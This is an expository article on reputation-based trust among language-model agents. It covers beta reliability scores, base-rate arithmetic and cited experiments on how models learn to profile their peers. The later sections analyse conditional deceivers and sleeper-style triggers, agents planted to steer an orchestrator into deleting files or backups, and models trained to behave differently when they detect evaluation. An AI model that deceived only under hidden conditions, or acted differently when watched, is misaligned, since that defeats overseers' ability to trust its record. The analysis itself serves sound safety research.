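# Why an agent's good record does not establish that its claims are true, and the limits of reputation-based defences

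## What is reliability-weighted trust between agents?

Reliability-weighted trust is a way for one agent to decide how much to believe another, based on how often the other has been right before. Auction sites used the same principle in seller ratings before large language models existed. The agents that matter most here are programs that run on these models and call on one another to complete tasks.

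Suppose a company runs an orchestrating agent, a program that splits a job into parts and hands them to other agents. The orchestrator has to determine whether a software library in the company's product contains a certain security flaw, so it asks three agents. One answers that the flaw is there, and two answer that it isn't. All three explanations sound plausible, the orchestrator has no access to the library's source code, and the answer is due before anyone could check. But the orchestrator does have a log of each agent's last fifty answers to similar questions, marked right or wrong.

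In a common set-up, such as the one in *ORCH* (2026), three language models from different providers analyse the same question independently, and a separate merging model compares their answers and issues a single one. An orchestrator without a log would have to go with the majority, judge the explanations by their prose, or rely on each model's brand. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* that orchestrators often rely on the brand even when other evidence contradicts it.

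Each of the three agents is a *peer*, another agent whose messages the orchestrator receives and may rely on. A peer's answer is a *claim*, a particular statement that is true or false. The log is the peer's *record*, the history of its past claims or tasks, with their outcomes where the orchestrator has them. The notes on who was right are *outcome feedback*, later evidence about whether a claim was true. *Reliability* is the rate at which a peer's claims of a given kind are true, and *reliability weighting* means giving a peer's messages more or less influence based on an estimate of that rate. The orchestrator has to estimate reliability from the record, which is a sample, because nobody can observe the rate directly.

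### From a record to a number

The obvious guess is the share of past claims that were right. It behaves badly on short records, since a peer with one correct answer to its name would score 100%. The usual repair adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

estimated reliability = (right + 1) / (right + wrong + 2)

A peer with 48 right answers and 2 wrong ones gets a trust score of 49/52, or about 0.94, slightly below its raw accuracy of 0.96. A peer with no record gets 1/2, and one correct answer raises that only to 2/3.

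Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, made this formula the core of a rating engine for online commerce. In their example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give 8/10. The two imaginary outcomes follow from assuming that the peer is right with some fixed probability p, and that before any evidence every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. *Trust beyond reputation* (2011) equates this uniform starting point with complete uncertainty. The chance of seeing a particular run of r right and w wrong answers is then p^r × (1 − p)^w. Bayes' rule gives an updated distribution over p, the beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and w + 1, whose mean is the formula above.

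The single number doesn't show how wide the distribution is. Seven right and one wrong gives 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.12, while seventy-nine right and nineteen wrong gives 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. An orchestrator should probably treat these two peers differently when the stakes are high. TRAVOS, a trust model that extends Jøsang and Ismail's, therefore reports a separate confidence figure, which *Explaining reputation assessments* (2020) describes as the share of the distribution within a set range around the mean.

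The model assumes that p, the probability representing a peer's behaviour, never changes, which is why ElSalamouny (2009) calls it static. Jøsang and Ismail partly address this with a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the old counts each time new feedback comes in. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, instead discount evidence according to its age in Cairn, a platform where agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used. Evidence there loses half its weight every three days. Forgetting also limits how much evidence a peer can accumulate. With a factor of 0.9, the counts can never add up to more than ten, so even a flawless peer's score stays below 11/12.

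### A vote in which the record decides

Give the three peers in the library case the following records.

| Peer | Answer | Right | Wrong | Estimated reliability | Odds of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | flaw present | 48 | 2 | 0.94 | 49 to 3 (16.3) |
| B | flaw absent | 30 | 20 | 0.60 | 31 to 21 (1.48) |
| C | flaw absent | 27 | 23 | 0.54 | 28 to 24 (1.17) |

With one vote each, "absent" wins by two to one. Now weight the votes. Suppose that the peers make their mistakes independently, that each is as accurate on flawed libraries as on sound ones, and that the orchestrator had no leaning either way beforehand. Then the odds on each side multiply: 16.3 for "present", against 1.48 × 1.17, or about 1.72, for "absent". The ratio is roughly 9.5 to 1, which makes the probability of a flaw about 0.90. The lone peer has outvoted the pair, and only the records did it. (Implementations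 often add the logarithms of the odds instead of multiplying the odds, which comes to the same thing. A peer at exactly 0.5 then has a weight of zero, as it should, since its answers carry no more information than coin flips.)

Two defensible weighting rules can give opposite answers about the library from the same three records. If the orchestrator used each agent's estimated reliability as its weight, A would have a weight of 0.94 and the other two a combined 1.13, so the majority would win. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a weight of this flatter type for agents that vote on what enters a shared knowledge base. The protocol mixes each agent's beta score with a network-wide trust score, and sets a floor and a ceiling so that every agent keeps some influence and none can dominate. This more cautious rule gives up some accuracy when the high scorer is right but limits the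 damage when the high scorer is wrong.

### Whose observations, and of what

So far the log has been the orchestrator's own, but often it includes reports from other agents. Suppose the orchestrator has dealt with peer A only four times, three of them with good outcomes. Its own record gives an estimate of 4/6, or 0.67. Other agents report 45 more good outcomes and one bad one. Jøsang and Ismail's rule pools the records by adding the counts, which gives 48 good outcomes and 2 bad ones. The estimate is again 0.94, as before, but 46 of the 50 entries now come from other agents' reports.

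A *reputation score* summarises a peer's standing and rests at least partly on other agents' reports. Jøsang and Ismail's notation labels each reputation with the name of whoever supplied the feedback, because they think there is no objective reputation for it to approximate. They also let the user discount each report according to the reporter's own standing. TRAVOS computes "interaction trust", from an agent's own dealings, separately from "witness reputation", and combines the two only at the end. A system that stores only the final score, such as 0.94, loses this information about where the score came from.

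The number also combines competence with sincerity. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that a reliable informant must be competent, meaning that she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share it. Benevolence is called sincerity here. For a program, sincerity need mean only that it reports what its own information best supports.

Language-model agents can fail in competence or in sincerity. An agent that confidently cites a source that doesn't exist has failed in competence, and Johnson notes that such hallucinations involve no hostile intent and look exactly like real knowledge. An agent with a private instruction to steer the orchestrator into deleting files, of the kind Mao and colleagues planted in their tests, has failed in sincerity, though it may be very good at its job. The record counts both failures as "wrong" and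 any correct answer as "right", whatever produced it. But competence on a given kind of question is usually fairly steady, whereas sincerity can depend on the audience and on what the speaker stands to gain. Sperber and colleagues give the example of someone you can generally trust on Japanese prints, though less so when she is selling one.

### Where outcome feedback comes from

Somebody or something has to mark each past claim right or wrong, and the record can be no better than the marking.

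The cleanest source is a program that checks the work. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a team of coding agents whose orchestrator keeps updating its estimate of whether the current code will pass its unit tests, which are small automatic checks written for each function. A test runner then determines whether the code passes. This takes little effort and the result is hard to dispute, but it covers only the tests, and code that passes them all can still fail on an input that nobody thought to test.

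Later events can also settle a claim, as when a forecast comes true or fails. But many claims are never tested this way, and the untested ones aren't a random sample. If a peer wrongly reports that a library is safe, the error may surface only when an attacker finds the flaw. Until then, an orchestrator that treats the absence of a known error as success will credit the peer with a correct answer.

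People supplied most of the feedback in the older systems. Jøsang and Ismail list the weaknesses of this feedback: people may not bother to leave a rating, they are reluctant to leave a negative one, and it is hard to ensure they are honest. One site of the period avoided these problems by having its own staff make test purchases, which provides better evidence but costs much more.

Language models can now replace human raters. In Cairn, a small judge model can read each tool call with an excerpt of the result and write a rating, using negligible resources compared with the call itself. Chard and colleagues also had a judge model rate nearly 15,000 comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social platform for autonomous agents. When a second model re-rated 3,306 of the comments, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.85, with most of the disagreement on middling cases. This is good consistency,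 but both models could still be wrong. The judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.02 with the platform's own "karma" points, so an orchestrator that used karma as its feedback would have trusted a very different set of agents from one that used the judge.

An agent's reliability can also be scored from the verdicts of other agents. In Johnson's protocol, an agent's score rises when the group accepts its contribution or when its vote matches the final decision, and falls when the group rejects its contribution or decides the other way. This measures agreement with the group, so an agent that is right when the group is wrong loses standing. Johnson concedes that the protocol cannot detect hallucinated content, because the agent that contributed it followed every rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the same underlying difficulty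 with human testimony. If I check Alice's statements by asking Bill, I need some reason to trust Bill, and if I get that reason from Carly, I need some reason to trust her too.

Chard and colleagues distinguish the outcome, which is what happened, from the rating, which is testimony about it. The score calculation works when the ratings are accurate. In their simulation of error-prone agents with truthful raters, the final scores were within 0.017 of the agents' true accuracy on average.

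The effect of unsound marking depends on the kind of errors the checker makes. If it mislabels one claim in ten at random, a peer that is right 94% of the time will be recorded as right about 85% of the time (0.94 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.1). Every peer's score moves towards the middle, but their order stays the same, so weighting still helps somewhat. If the checker instead runs on the same language model as the peer and has the same blind spots, it marks the peer's errors as correct, and the peer gets a nearly perfect record without being any more reliable. A longer record doesn't help with this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how often the checker approves the peer's claims.

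### Where agents use it, and why it appeals

According to Jøsang and Ismail, auction sites such as eBay were the first websites to run reputation schemes, and merchant ratings and product reviews came later. In these centralised systems, one operator holds all the scores. *Trust Representation and Aggregation in a Distributed Agent System* (2006) contrasts them with distributed systems, such as the peer-to-peer networks used for file sharing, which have no central operator to keep the scores.

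Language-model agents now use both designs. Cairn is a central service that anyone can query. Papamarkou and colleagues argue that an orchestrator should hold explicit beliefs about how reliable its agents are and update those beliefs as results come in. Other researchers give a model its peers' history and train it to decide for itself which peers to believe.

Weighting agents by reputation can bring modest but worthwhile gains. In Johnson's simulation of 100 agents, it raised the precision of the group's decisions by 3.2 percentage points under moderate adversity and by 6.9 under heavier adversity. The agents were simple behavioural types, not language models, so the figures are at best a rough guide. Having agents commit to their votes before seeing anyone else's added more than 8 points.

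The main attraction of the method is that it takes little work to use. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Context Learning* that when an agent can't establish the right answer from the exchange in front of it, it should evaluate the speaker instead of the claim, which is often easier. The difference is huge in the library case, where the orchestrator can judge the peer by counting entries in a log but would have to obtain and understand the source code to judge the claim. Sperber and colleagues cite experiments in which even three-year-olds took an informant's past accuracy into account when choosing whom to believe.

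## Why does a good record not show that the present claim is true?

In the library case, peer A outvoted the other two because it had been right 48 times out of 50. That record estimates A's reliability, but the orchestrator needs to know whether this particular library has the flaw. To infer that from the record, it must also assume that the process that produced the old answers produced the new one, that the new claim belongs to the same class as the logged claims, and that nobody chose the claim, or when to make it, because it would mislead. The log covers only the old claims, so it can't confirm these assumptions about how the new claim relates to them.

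### What the log leaves open

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, studies the human version of the problem, in which a layperson has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He imagines you sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Even a perfect record from last week wouldn't support his descriptions now, because last week he could see the cars. An agent could similarly have lost its connection to the database it used to consult, or a different model could be running under the same name.

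It is also hard to decide which of A's past answers to compare the new claim with. Suppose that 40 answers concerned flaws already listed in a public database, and all were correct, while 10 concerned newly discovered flaws, and 8 were correct. The usual formula gives 0.94 for the whole log, 0.98 for the listed flaws and 0.75 for the new ones. An orchestrator asking about a new flaw should presumably use 0.75, but that figure is based on only ten answers. Splitting those ten by programming language or library size would give a closer match to the new claim, but would leave fewer answers in each group.

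Evaluators of AI agents face a similar gap between tests and real use. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) examine tests in which an agent attempts single steps of a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources, and fails every time. This result supports a claim about real use only if the agent is never more likely to complete a step in real use than in the test, whatever has happened beforehand. They call this the transport assumption and point out that the tests don't check whether it holds.

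A variation on one of their examples shows why it isn't enough for the assumption to hold on average. Suppose a hidden random draw at the start of each job makes a peer get everything in that job wrong 5% of the time and everything right otherwise. If each log entry comes from a different job, the log shows an ordinary error rate of 5%. An orchestrator that treats errors as independent and asks for three answers within one job would expect all three to be wrong in one job out of 8,000, but they would all be wrong in one out of 20.

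Goldman nevertheless thinks that track records may be a layperson's best evidence, and he has a good answer to the worry that laypeople can't assess them. In 2000, an ordinary person couldn't check the prediction that there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a layperson can infer that the predictor has information and methods that others lack. Luck is a poor explanation, particularly when each question has many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands.

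This inference establishes competence but not sincerity. Goldman treats a speaker's interests and biases as a separate source of evidence. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. The pharmaceutical-sponsored researchers may have been just as skilled, but a reader who knew only how skilled they were would have misjudged how far to trust their favourable conclusions.

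### Bayes' rule for a single claim

Now grant all three premises. A peer's reliability, measured over a mixed log, can still be very different from the probability that its present claim is true. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × (chance of this report if the claim is true ÷ chance of this report if the claim is false)

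Suppose one library in 1,000 has a particular flaw, and a peer gives the right answer 95% of the time on flawed and sound libraries alike. Before the peer checks a library, the odds that it has the flaw are 1 to 999. If the peer then reports the flaw, that report is 19 times as likely if the flaw is there as if it isn't (0.95 against 0.05). The odds become 19 to 999, so the probability that the library has the flaw is about 1.9%.

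Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100,000 libraries, 100 have the flaw, and the peer flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 sound ones, so 95 of its 5,090 flags are correct.

The 95% is the chance that a report is correct given whether the library has a flaw, but the orchestrator needs the chance that the library has a flaw given the report. The weighted vote in the library case put the chance of a flaw at 90% only because it started from even odds. Starting from a chance of 1 in 1,000, the same three votes give less than 1%.

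A separate log of "flaw present" answers would reveal the problem, since about 98% of them would turn out to be false. But this peer answers "flaw present" only about 5 times in 100, so a log of fifty answers would contain two or three of them. A peer can also get an excellent log on such questions without examining anything. If it always answers "absent", it has a 95% chance of getting fifty in a row right (0.999^50), and the formula then gives it a reliability of 0.98.

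Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), reached much the same conclusion without the arithmetic. He bases trust on track record, holding that people believe witnesses because experience has shown them that reports usually match the facts, not because they can see any connection between the two in advance. But he adds that the unlikeliness of an event counts against any report of it, so a hearer should ask which would be more surprising, the event or false testimony. He cites a Roman proverb that some stories would be unbelievable even from Cato, who was famous for his honesty. In the library example, an error by the peer has a probability of 1 in 20 and a flaw has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the error would be much less surprising.

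### Why a lottery report is different

If people applied Hume's test to every report of an unlikely event, they would disbelieve almost every lottery result they read. Suppose the same peer, who is right 95% of the time, reports that number 412,907 has won a lottery with a million numbers. The prior probability of this claim was one in a million, far lower than that of the flaw. Yet if the peer's errors are spread evenly across the wrong numbers, the probability that 412,907 won is 95%.

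If 412,907 won, the peer reports it with probability 0.95. If another number won, the peer reports 412,907 only by making an error, which has probability 0.05, and by picking that number out of 999,999 wrong ones. The report is therefore about 19 million times more likely if it is true. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999,999 by that factor gives odds of 19 to 1 that the report is true.

By contrast, the peer can be wrong about a sound library only by reporting a flaw. Every such error is a false alarm, so nothing offsets the low prior probability of a flaw.

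Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814) considers a witness who is right nine times in ten. If the witness reports that number 79 was drawn from an urn of 1,000 numbers, the probability that 79 was drawn is 9/10. If he reports that a white ball was drawn from an urn with one white ball and 999 black ones, the probability that the ball was white is 9/1008, or less than 1%. Laplace was arguing against writers who thought that a witness deserves the same belief whether the event is ordinary or extraordinary.

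One formula covers both cases. Let r be the peer's reliability, and let s be the share of its false reports that would take the form of this particular claim:

odds after the report = odds before the report × r ÷ ((1 − r) × s)

The value of s is 1 for a yes-or-no question and 1/999,999 for the lottery with evenly spread errors. The lottery result is very sensitive to s, as the following figures show for a peer that is right 95% of the time.

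| Share of false reports that name this number | Probability that the number won |
|---|---|
| 1 in 999,999 (errors spread evenly) | 95% |
| about 1 in 53,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 9 | 0.02% |
| all of them | 0.002% |

The result changes if the witness favours a particular number when he lies. Laplace imagines that the witness to the urn of 1,000 numbers has a large stake on number 79 and names it in one of every nine lies. If he reports 79, the probability that it came out is then 9/120, or 7.5%, instead of 9/10. The stake also makes him likelier to report 79 truthfully when it does come out, but Laplace calculates that this raises the probability to at most 10/121. Hume also lists an interest in the matter among the grounds for doubting a witness.

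A reader probably could not detect the stake from the log, because the log does not distinguish lies from honest mistakes. Laplace, in *On the Probability of Testimonies* (1820), separates the chance v that a witness isn't trying to deceive from the chance k that he has the facts right. On a yes-or-no question he speaks the truth with probability vk + (1 − v)(1 − k), because a liar who has the facts wrong tells the truth by accident. A witness who never lies but misreads one ticket in twenty scores 0.95, the same as one who never misreads but lies one time in twenty.

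Their errors differ, though. Misreadings tend to produce numbers that look like the winning one, whereas lies give whichever number benefits the liar. An orchestrator could try to estimate s from the wrong answers in the log, but a good peer has given very few of those. Laplace concedes that including all such circumstances in a formula would be very difficult.

### What fifty correct answers establish

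These calculations treated the 95% as known, but a short log leaves a lot of room for error even when it contains no mistakes.

Suppose a peer has been right 50 times out of 50. If its true error rate is e, the chance of such a run is (1 − e)^50. This falls to 5% when e = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. So at 95% confidence, fifty correct claims rule out only error rates above 5.8%. For n claims without an error, the limit is roughly 3/n, which gives 6% here, and the beta model from the previous section gives 5.7%. Peer A, with two errors in fifty, could have an error rate of up to about 12% at the same confidence level.

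A good record is even weaker evidence when the orchestrator chooses the peer with the best record from many. A peer that errs 5% of the time has about an 8% chance of giving fifty correct answers in a row, so about eight of every 100 such peers will have logs with no errors. An orchestrator that picks the best log will choose one of those eight, and that peer will still be wrong 5% of the time.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests in which a model produces no harmful output, and traces that arithmetic to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An evaluator needs 299 trials without harmful output to rule out a harm rate of 1% at 95% confidence, and about 30,000 to rule out a rate of one in 10,000.

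Clean results still have some value in Kaur's analysis. A clean result over 520 trials raises the odds of a 0.5% harm rate relative to a 1% rate by a factor of nearly 14, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate. For 0.05% relative to 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. Kaur works at a security vendor's research lab, but anyone can check the calculations. A good log therefore gives an orchestrator a fair amount of evidence about common errors but very little about rare ones, which may be the more damaging.

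Kaur sets three conditions for inferring a system's behaviour in use from its behaviour in a test. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must resemble those the system will receive later, and passing must reflect a lasting property of the system rather than its having learned to pass. A longer log drawn from the same kind of situation helps only with sample size.

### An honest peer and a conditional deceiver

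A *conditional deceiver* behaves like an honest peer until some condition holds, and then misleads. The condition might be a date, a particular customer's name in the request, or a sum of money above some threshold. If the condition hasn't yet arisen, no number of observations will distinguish such a peer from an honest one.

Let H be an honest peer, with whatever ordinary error rate it has, and let D be a deceiver that answers exactly as H would, errors included, as long as its condition doesn't hold. The log contains questions q₁ to qₙ and answers a₁ to aₙ, and the condition held for none of them. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of this sequence of answers from H is a product with one factor per answer:

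P(log | H) = P(a₁ | q₁, H) × P(a₂ | q₂, earlier entries, H) × … × P(aₙ | qₙ, earlier entries, H)

Replace H by D. Since D answers as H would at every step, every factor stays the same, and so does the product. The ratio P(log | D) ÷ P(log | H) is therefore exactly 1, and Bayes' rule gives

odds of D against H after the log = odds of D against H before the log

The odds don't depend on n, the length of the log, so they are the same after fifty entries as after fifty million. Outcome feedback doesn't change this, because whether an answer was right depends on the answer and the facts, and both are the same for the two peers. The proof assumes that questions arrive in the same way whichever peer the orchestrator has. If D could bring about its own condition, a log in which the condition hadn't arisen would count slightly in the peer's favour.

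*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a version of this for evaluations of language models. If two hypotheses about a model agree on everything an evaluator can observe but disagree elsewhere, no test that uses only the observed behaviour can tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional on such a pair of hypotheses existing, so it doesn't cover every case.

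The same paper gives a toy example in which an agent crosses a grid containing lethal lava. The evaluator tests it on 1,000 layouts, all with visible guardrails around the bridge. One possible agent always avoids the lava. Another avoids it only when it sees plenty of guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Both pass all 1,000 trials, and another thousand with guardrails would not distinguish them. In real use, guardrails are present only half the time.

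Santos-Grueiro also used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to make a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, comply when a prompt carried explicit signs of an evaluation and behave differently when the signs were only implicit. Because this behaviour was trained in deliberately, the experiment shows that such a model can exist, but not how often one would arise by accident.

A log without lies is evidence against a deceiver who lies only under some condition, if that condition would have come up in the log by chance. Suppose the condition holds for a fraction c of claims, and the peer's lies are always discovered. Fifty claims without a lie then multiply the odds that the peer is such a deceiver by (1 − c)^50. If c is 1 in 10, the factor is about 0.005, which is strong evidence against this deceiver. If c is 1 in 1,000, the factor is 0.95, so the odds barely change. If the deceiver is waiting for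 a date that hasn't come, the factor is 1 and the odds don't change at all.

A peer can't act on a condition it can't detect, so hiding the condition would also help. Santos-Grueiro derives a bound of √(2I) on the difference between a model's behaviour under evaluation and in use, where I measures how much the model's observations reveal about which of the two it is in. If they reveal nothing, its behaviour must be the same in both. But the bound loosens quickly as I grows. At 0.02 bits, it already permits a difference of 0.2, on a scale where 1 means completely different behaviour. An orchestrator also often can't hide the relevant fact. For example, an agent that handles a customer's account needs to know whose account it is.

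### If deceivers are rare

The best reply is that the proof is correct but doesn't matter much. Perhaps only one peer in 1,000 is a conditional deceiver. If the honest ones are right 95% of the time, a randomly chosen peer is right about 94.9% of the time, even if every deceiver's condition holds today and every deceiver lies. People accept larger risks whenever they take a stranger's directions, so it would be absurd to refuse to rely on anyone because of a difference of 0.1 percentage points.

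This is often right as practical advice, but it depends on the figure of one in 1,000, which the orchestrator can't have got from the peer's log. The proof shows that reading the log doesn't change the orchestrator's odds. If it had started out believing that half of all peers were deceivers, it would still put the chance that this peer is a deceiver at one half after reading the same spotless log, and the expected accuracy would be 47.5%.

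The figure has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of who trained the peer and on what data, what instructions it runs under, and who can change them. It could also come from experience with similar peers, for example if an operator has run a thousand of them for a year and one has started to misbehave. This experience helps only if the condition that triggers misbehaviour has arisen for at least some of the thousand. If all of them are copies of one model with the same dormant instruction, set for next January, their thousand clean logs are no better evidence about January than a single log would be.

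Some philosophers think a hearer doesn't need any such figure. Goldman discusses Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, who hold that a bare assertion gives its hearer some reason to accept it, even without evidence that the speaker is reliable. On Burge's account, this entitlement doesn't rest on experience. If so, it applies equally to a peer with an empty log and one with fifty correct answers, so it can't explain why the log is a reason for trust. Goldman objects that this default doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other. The orchestrator would have some reason to believe A, who reports the flaw, and some reason to believe B, who denies it.

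Even a well-founded estimate of how many peers are deceivers can mislead, because deceivers may be much more common among the peers making a particular claim. Suppose that an honest coding agent recommends deleting the backups in one job out of 10,000, mistakes included, while a deceiver built to destroy data recommends it whenever its condition holds. Suppose also that one agent in 1,000 is such a deceiver and that the condition holds in the present job. Before an agent makes any recommendation, the odds that it is a deceiver are 1 to 999. If it recommends deleting the backups, the odds rise to about 10 to 1, because a deceiver is 10,000 times more likely than an honest agent to recommend this. The same reasoning applies to Laplace's witness with a stake on number 79. Even if the agent's log is spotless, the odds stay at about 10 to 1 until the orchestrator learns something about the backups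 or about where the agent came from.

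## What happens when language models learn to weigh peers by their record?

If an orchestrator runs on a language model, its operator can paste the log into the prompt and let the model decide whom to believe, rather than computing weights from the log. In principle, the model can combine a peer's record with its own view of the claim, which a formula for weighting votes can't do. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models learned to pick out the reliable peer and often gained accuracy by following it. They also adopted its errors, sometimes on questions they answered correctly when working alone.

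### Small models mostly ignored the record

Zhou and colleagues began with two models of about three billion parameters, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. Each model had two peers, and its prompt contained five past rounds in which one peer got every question right and the other got every question wrong. The researchers trained the models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and rewarded only a correct final answer.

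In one of two later tests, called "Flip", the peer with the perfect record gives a wrong answer and the peer with the terrible record gives the right one, so a model that relies on records should do much worse. With the peers' reasoning visible, Qwen's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on maths problems and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on coding problems. The model had mostly learned to compare the peers' explanations rather than rely on their records.

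In the "All-Wrong" test, both peers give wrong answers. When Qwen saw only the peers' answers, its accuracy on the maths problems fell from 73.0% to 5.4%, although the same model scored 64.9% when trained and tested without peers. It had learned to choose between the peers' answers and had largely stopped working out its own. The maths percentages are all multiples of 1/37, so the test set probably had only 37 problems, but a fall from 27 correct answers to 2 is far too large to be noise.

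### Profile first, answer second

Zhou and colleagues responded with Epistemic Context Learning, a method with two stages. In the first, the model sees only the past rounds and writes a profile of its peers. In the second, it receives this profile in place of the past rounds, along with the new question and the peers' current answers. Because the model writes the profile before it sees those answers, it can't base the profile on how convincing they sound.

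The method has two versions. In explicit profiling, the model names the most trustworthy peer, and during training it gets a reward of 1 for the right name and 0 for a wrong one. A separate reward for the final answer trains the second stage. In implicit profiling, the model writes a free summary, and the only reward, for the final answer, trains both stages. With reasoning visible, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 86.5% on the maths problems when it had everything in one prompt, 94.6% with implicit profiling and 100% with explicit profiling.

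The separation into stages seems essential. When the researchers added the naming reward to the one-prompt set-up, accuracy in the answers-only condition fell from 73.0% to 62.2%. They found that the model had learned to guess the reliable peer's name from cues in the current round instead of reading the history.

The model sees the questions from past rounds and each peer's answers, but not which answers were right, so it has to check them against its own knowledge. In one example, four players name the first day of spring in the United States. George says 21 March and the other three give dates in April or May, so a model that knows the date can credit George.

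A model that marks its peers' past answers from its own knowledge will tend to profile them worst on the subjects where it most needs help. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style multiple-choice questions, all five models checked identified the reliable peer more than 80% of the time. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the small models Qwen 3-4B and Qwen 3-8B did so only 40% to 52.5% of the time, where guessing among four peers would give 25%. When Qwen 3-8B saw only its peers' answers, it got 75.0% of the questions right if it had identified the reliable peer and 33.3% if it hadn't.

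### How much accuracy the profiles add

The main experiments used four peers and five past rounds. In the natural setting, the strong peer was Gemini 3 Flash and the other three were much smaller models, all trying to answer correctly. In the adversarial setting, Qwen3-30B played all four peers, arguing for the correct answer as one peer and for wrong answers as the other three.

The adversarial setting produced the largest gains. When it saw only its peers' answers, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.4% on MMLU-Pro without any history and 97.8% with explicit profiling. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 90.0% to 100% on GPQA. The trained Qwen 3-4B scored 82.2% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 75.6% for the much larger Qwen 3-30B without history. On GPQA, the larger model scored slightly higher, at 70.0% to 67.5%.

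Gains were smaller and less consistent in the natural setting. DeepSeek V3.2 improved from 77.5% to 85.0% on GPQA, but Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 92.5% to 85.0%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that Gemini had little to learn from a strong peer that was another copy of itself.

The test sets had 90 MMLU-Pro questions and 40 GPQA questions, so each GPQA question is worth 2.5 percentage points and many of the smaller differences could be chance. The adversarial setting also makes records unusually easy to interpret, because one peer is always right and the other three are always wrong. With reasoning visible, two past rounds were enough to raise Qwen 3-4B from 78.9% to 87.8% on MMLU-Pro. Peers A and B in the library case would be much harder to tell apart. If A is right 94% of the time and B 60%, B will do at least as well as A in about 16% of five-round histories.

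### When the trusted peer is wrong

Zhou and colleagues also ran the Flip test on larger models. These are the adversarial results with answers only and explicit profiling.

| Model and test set | Alone | Peers, no history | Peers and profile | Peers and profile, Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPQA | 90.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MMLU-Pro | 85.6% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |
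| DeepSeek V3.2, GPQA | 77.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, MMLU-Pro | 80.0% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, GPQA | 82.5% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, MMLU-Pro | 80.0% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |

On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash got 36 of 40 questions right when it worked alone, 39 when its trusted peer was right, and 14 when that peer was wrong. Every model in the table did worse under Flip than with no peers.

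Zhou and colleagues take the drop as confirmation that the method works, arguing that if the models were ignoring their profiles, the Flip scores would look like the scores without history. The inference is sound, and the 3B models that barely reacted to Flip are a useful contrast. But the drop also measures how much accuracy the models lose when the peer they trust is wrong. The method's benefit is hard to separate from this loss, because a model that lets a peer overrule its mistakes will also let that peer overrule some of its correct answers.

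Whether profiling peers is worth the risk depends on how often the trusted peer fails. The researchers did not run the Flip test on models without history, but if exactly one of the four peers is right under Flip, such a model faces the same mix of answers as usual and should score about the same. On that assumption, profiling raises Gemini's score by 10 points on ordinary GPQA questions and lowers it by 52.5 points on flipped ones, so it helps overall as long as fewer than 16% of questions are flipped. On MMLU-Pro the break-even point is about 43%. An honest peer with a good record would probably stay below both figures. A conditional deceiver could also stay below them and still do great damage by lying only on the questions with the highest stakes.

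Under the beta formula, a peer that was right five times out of five has an estimated reliability of only 6/7, or odds of 6 to 1 that it is right. Gemini's own odds on GPQA are about 9 to 1, so when the two disagree, Gemini should lean slightly towards its own answer on average. It mostly deferred instead, which is a fault even though the peer's record was perfect. The ordinary adversarial questions can't reveal this fault, because the trusted peer is right on all of them and a model that always deferred to it would score 100%.

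GPT-5-mini held up better, perhaps because it gave the profile less weight. That would also explain why profiling raised its MMLU-Pro score by only 3.4 points, compared with 13.4 for Gemini, even though it named the reliable peer about as often (98.9% of the time, against Gemini's 97.8%). Zhou and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-5-mini is better at checking answers for itself, but it scored lower than Gemini on MMLU-Pro when working alone.

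### Letting the agent answer first

The researchers tested models without history in the All-Wrong test, a comparison missing from Flip. They also tried a variant in which the agent first answers the new question itself, then receives that answer alongside the profile and the peers' answers. The scores below are for GPQA with answers only, when every peer is wrong.

| Model | Peers, no history | Explicit profile | Explicit profile and own answer first |
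|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 35.0% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.5% | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 77.5% | 72.5% | 80.0% |

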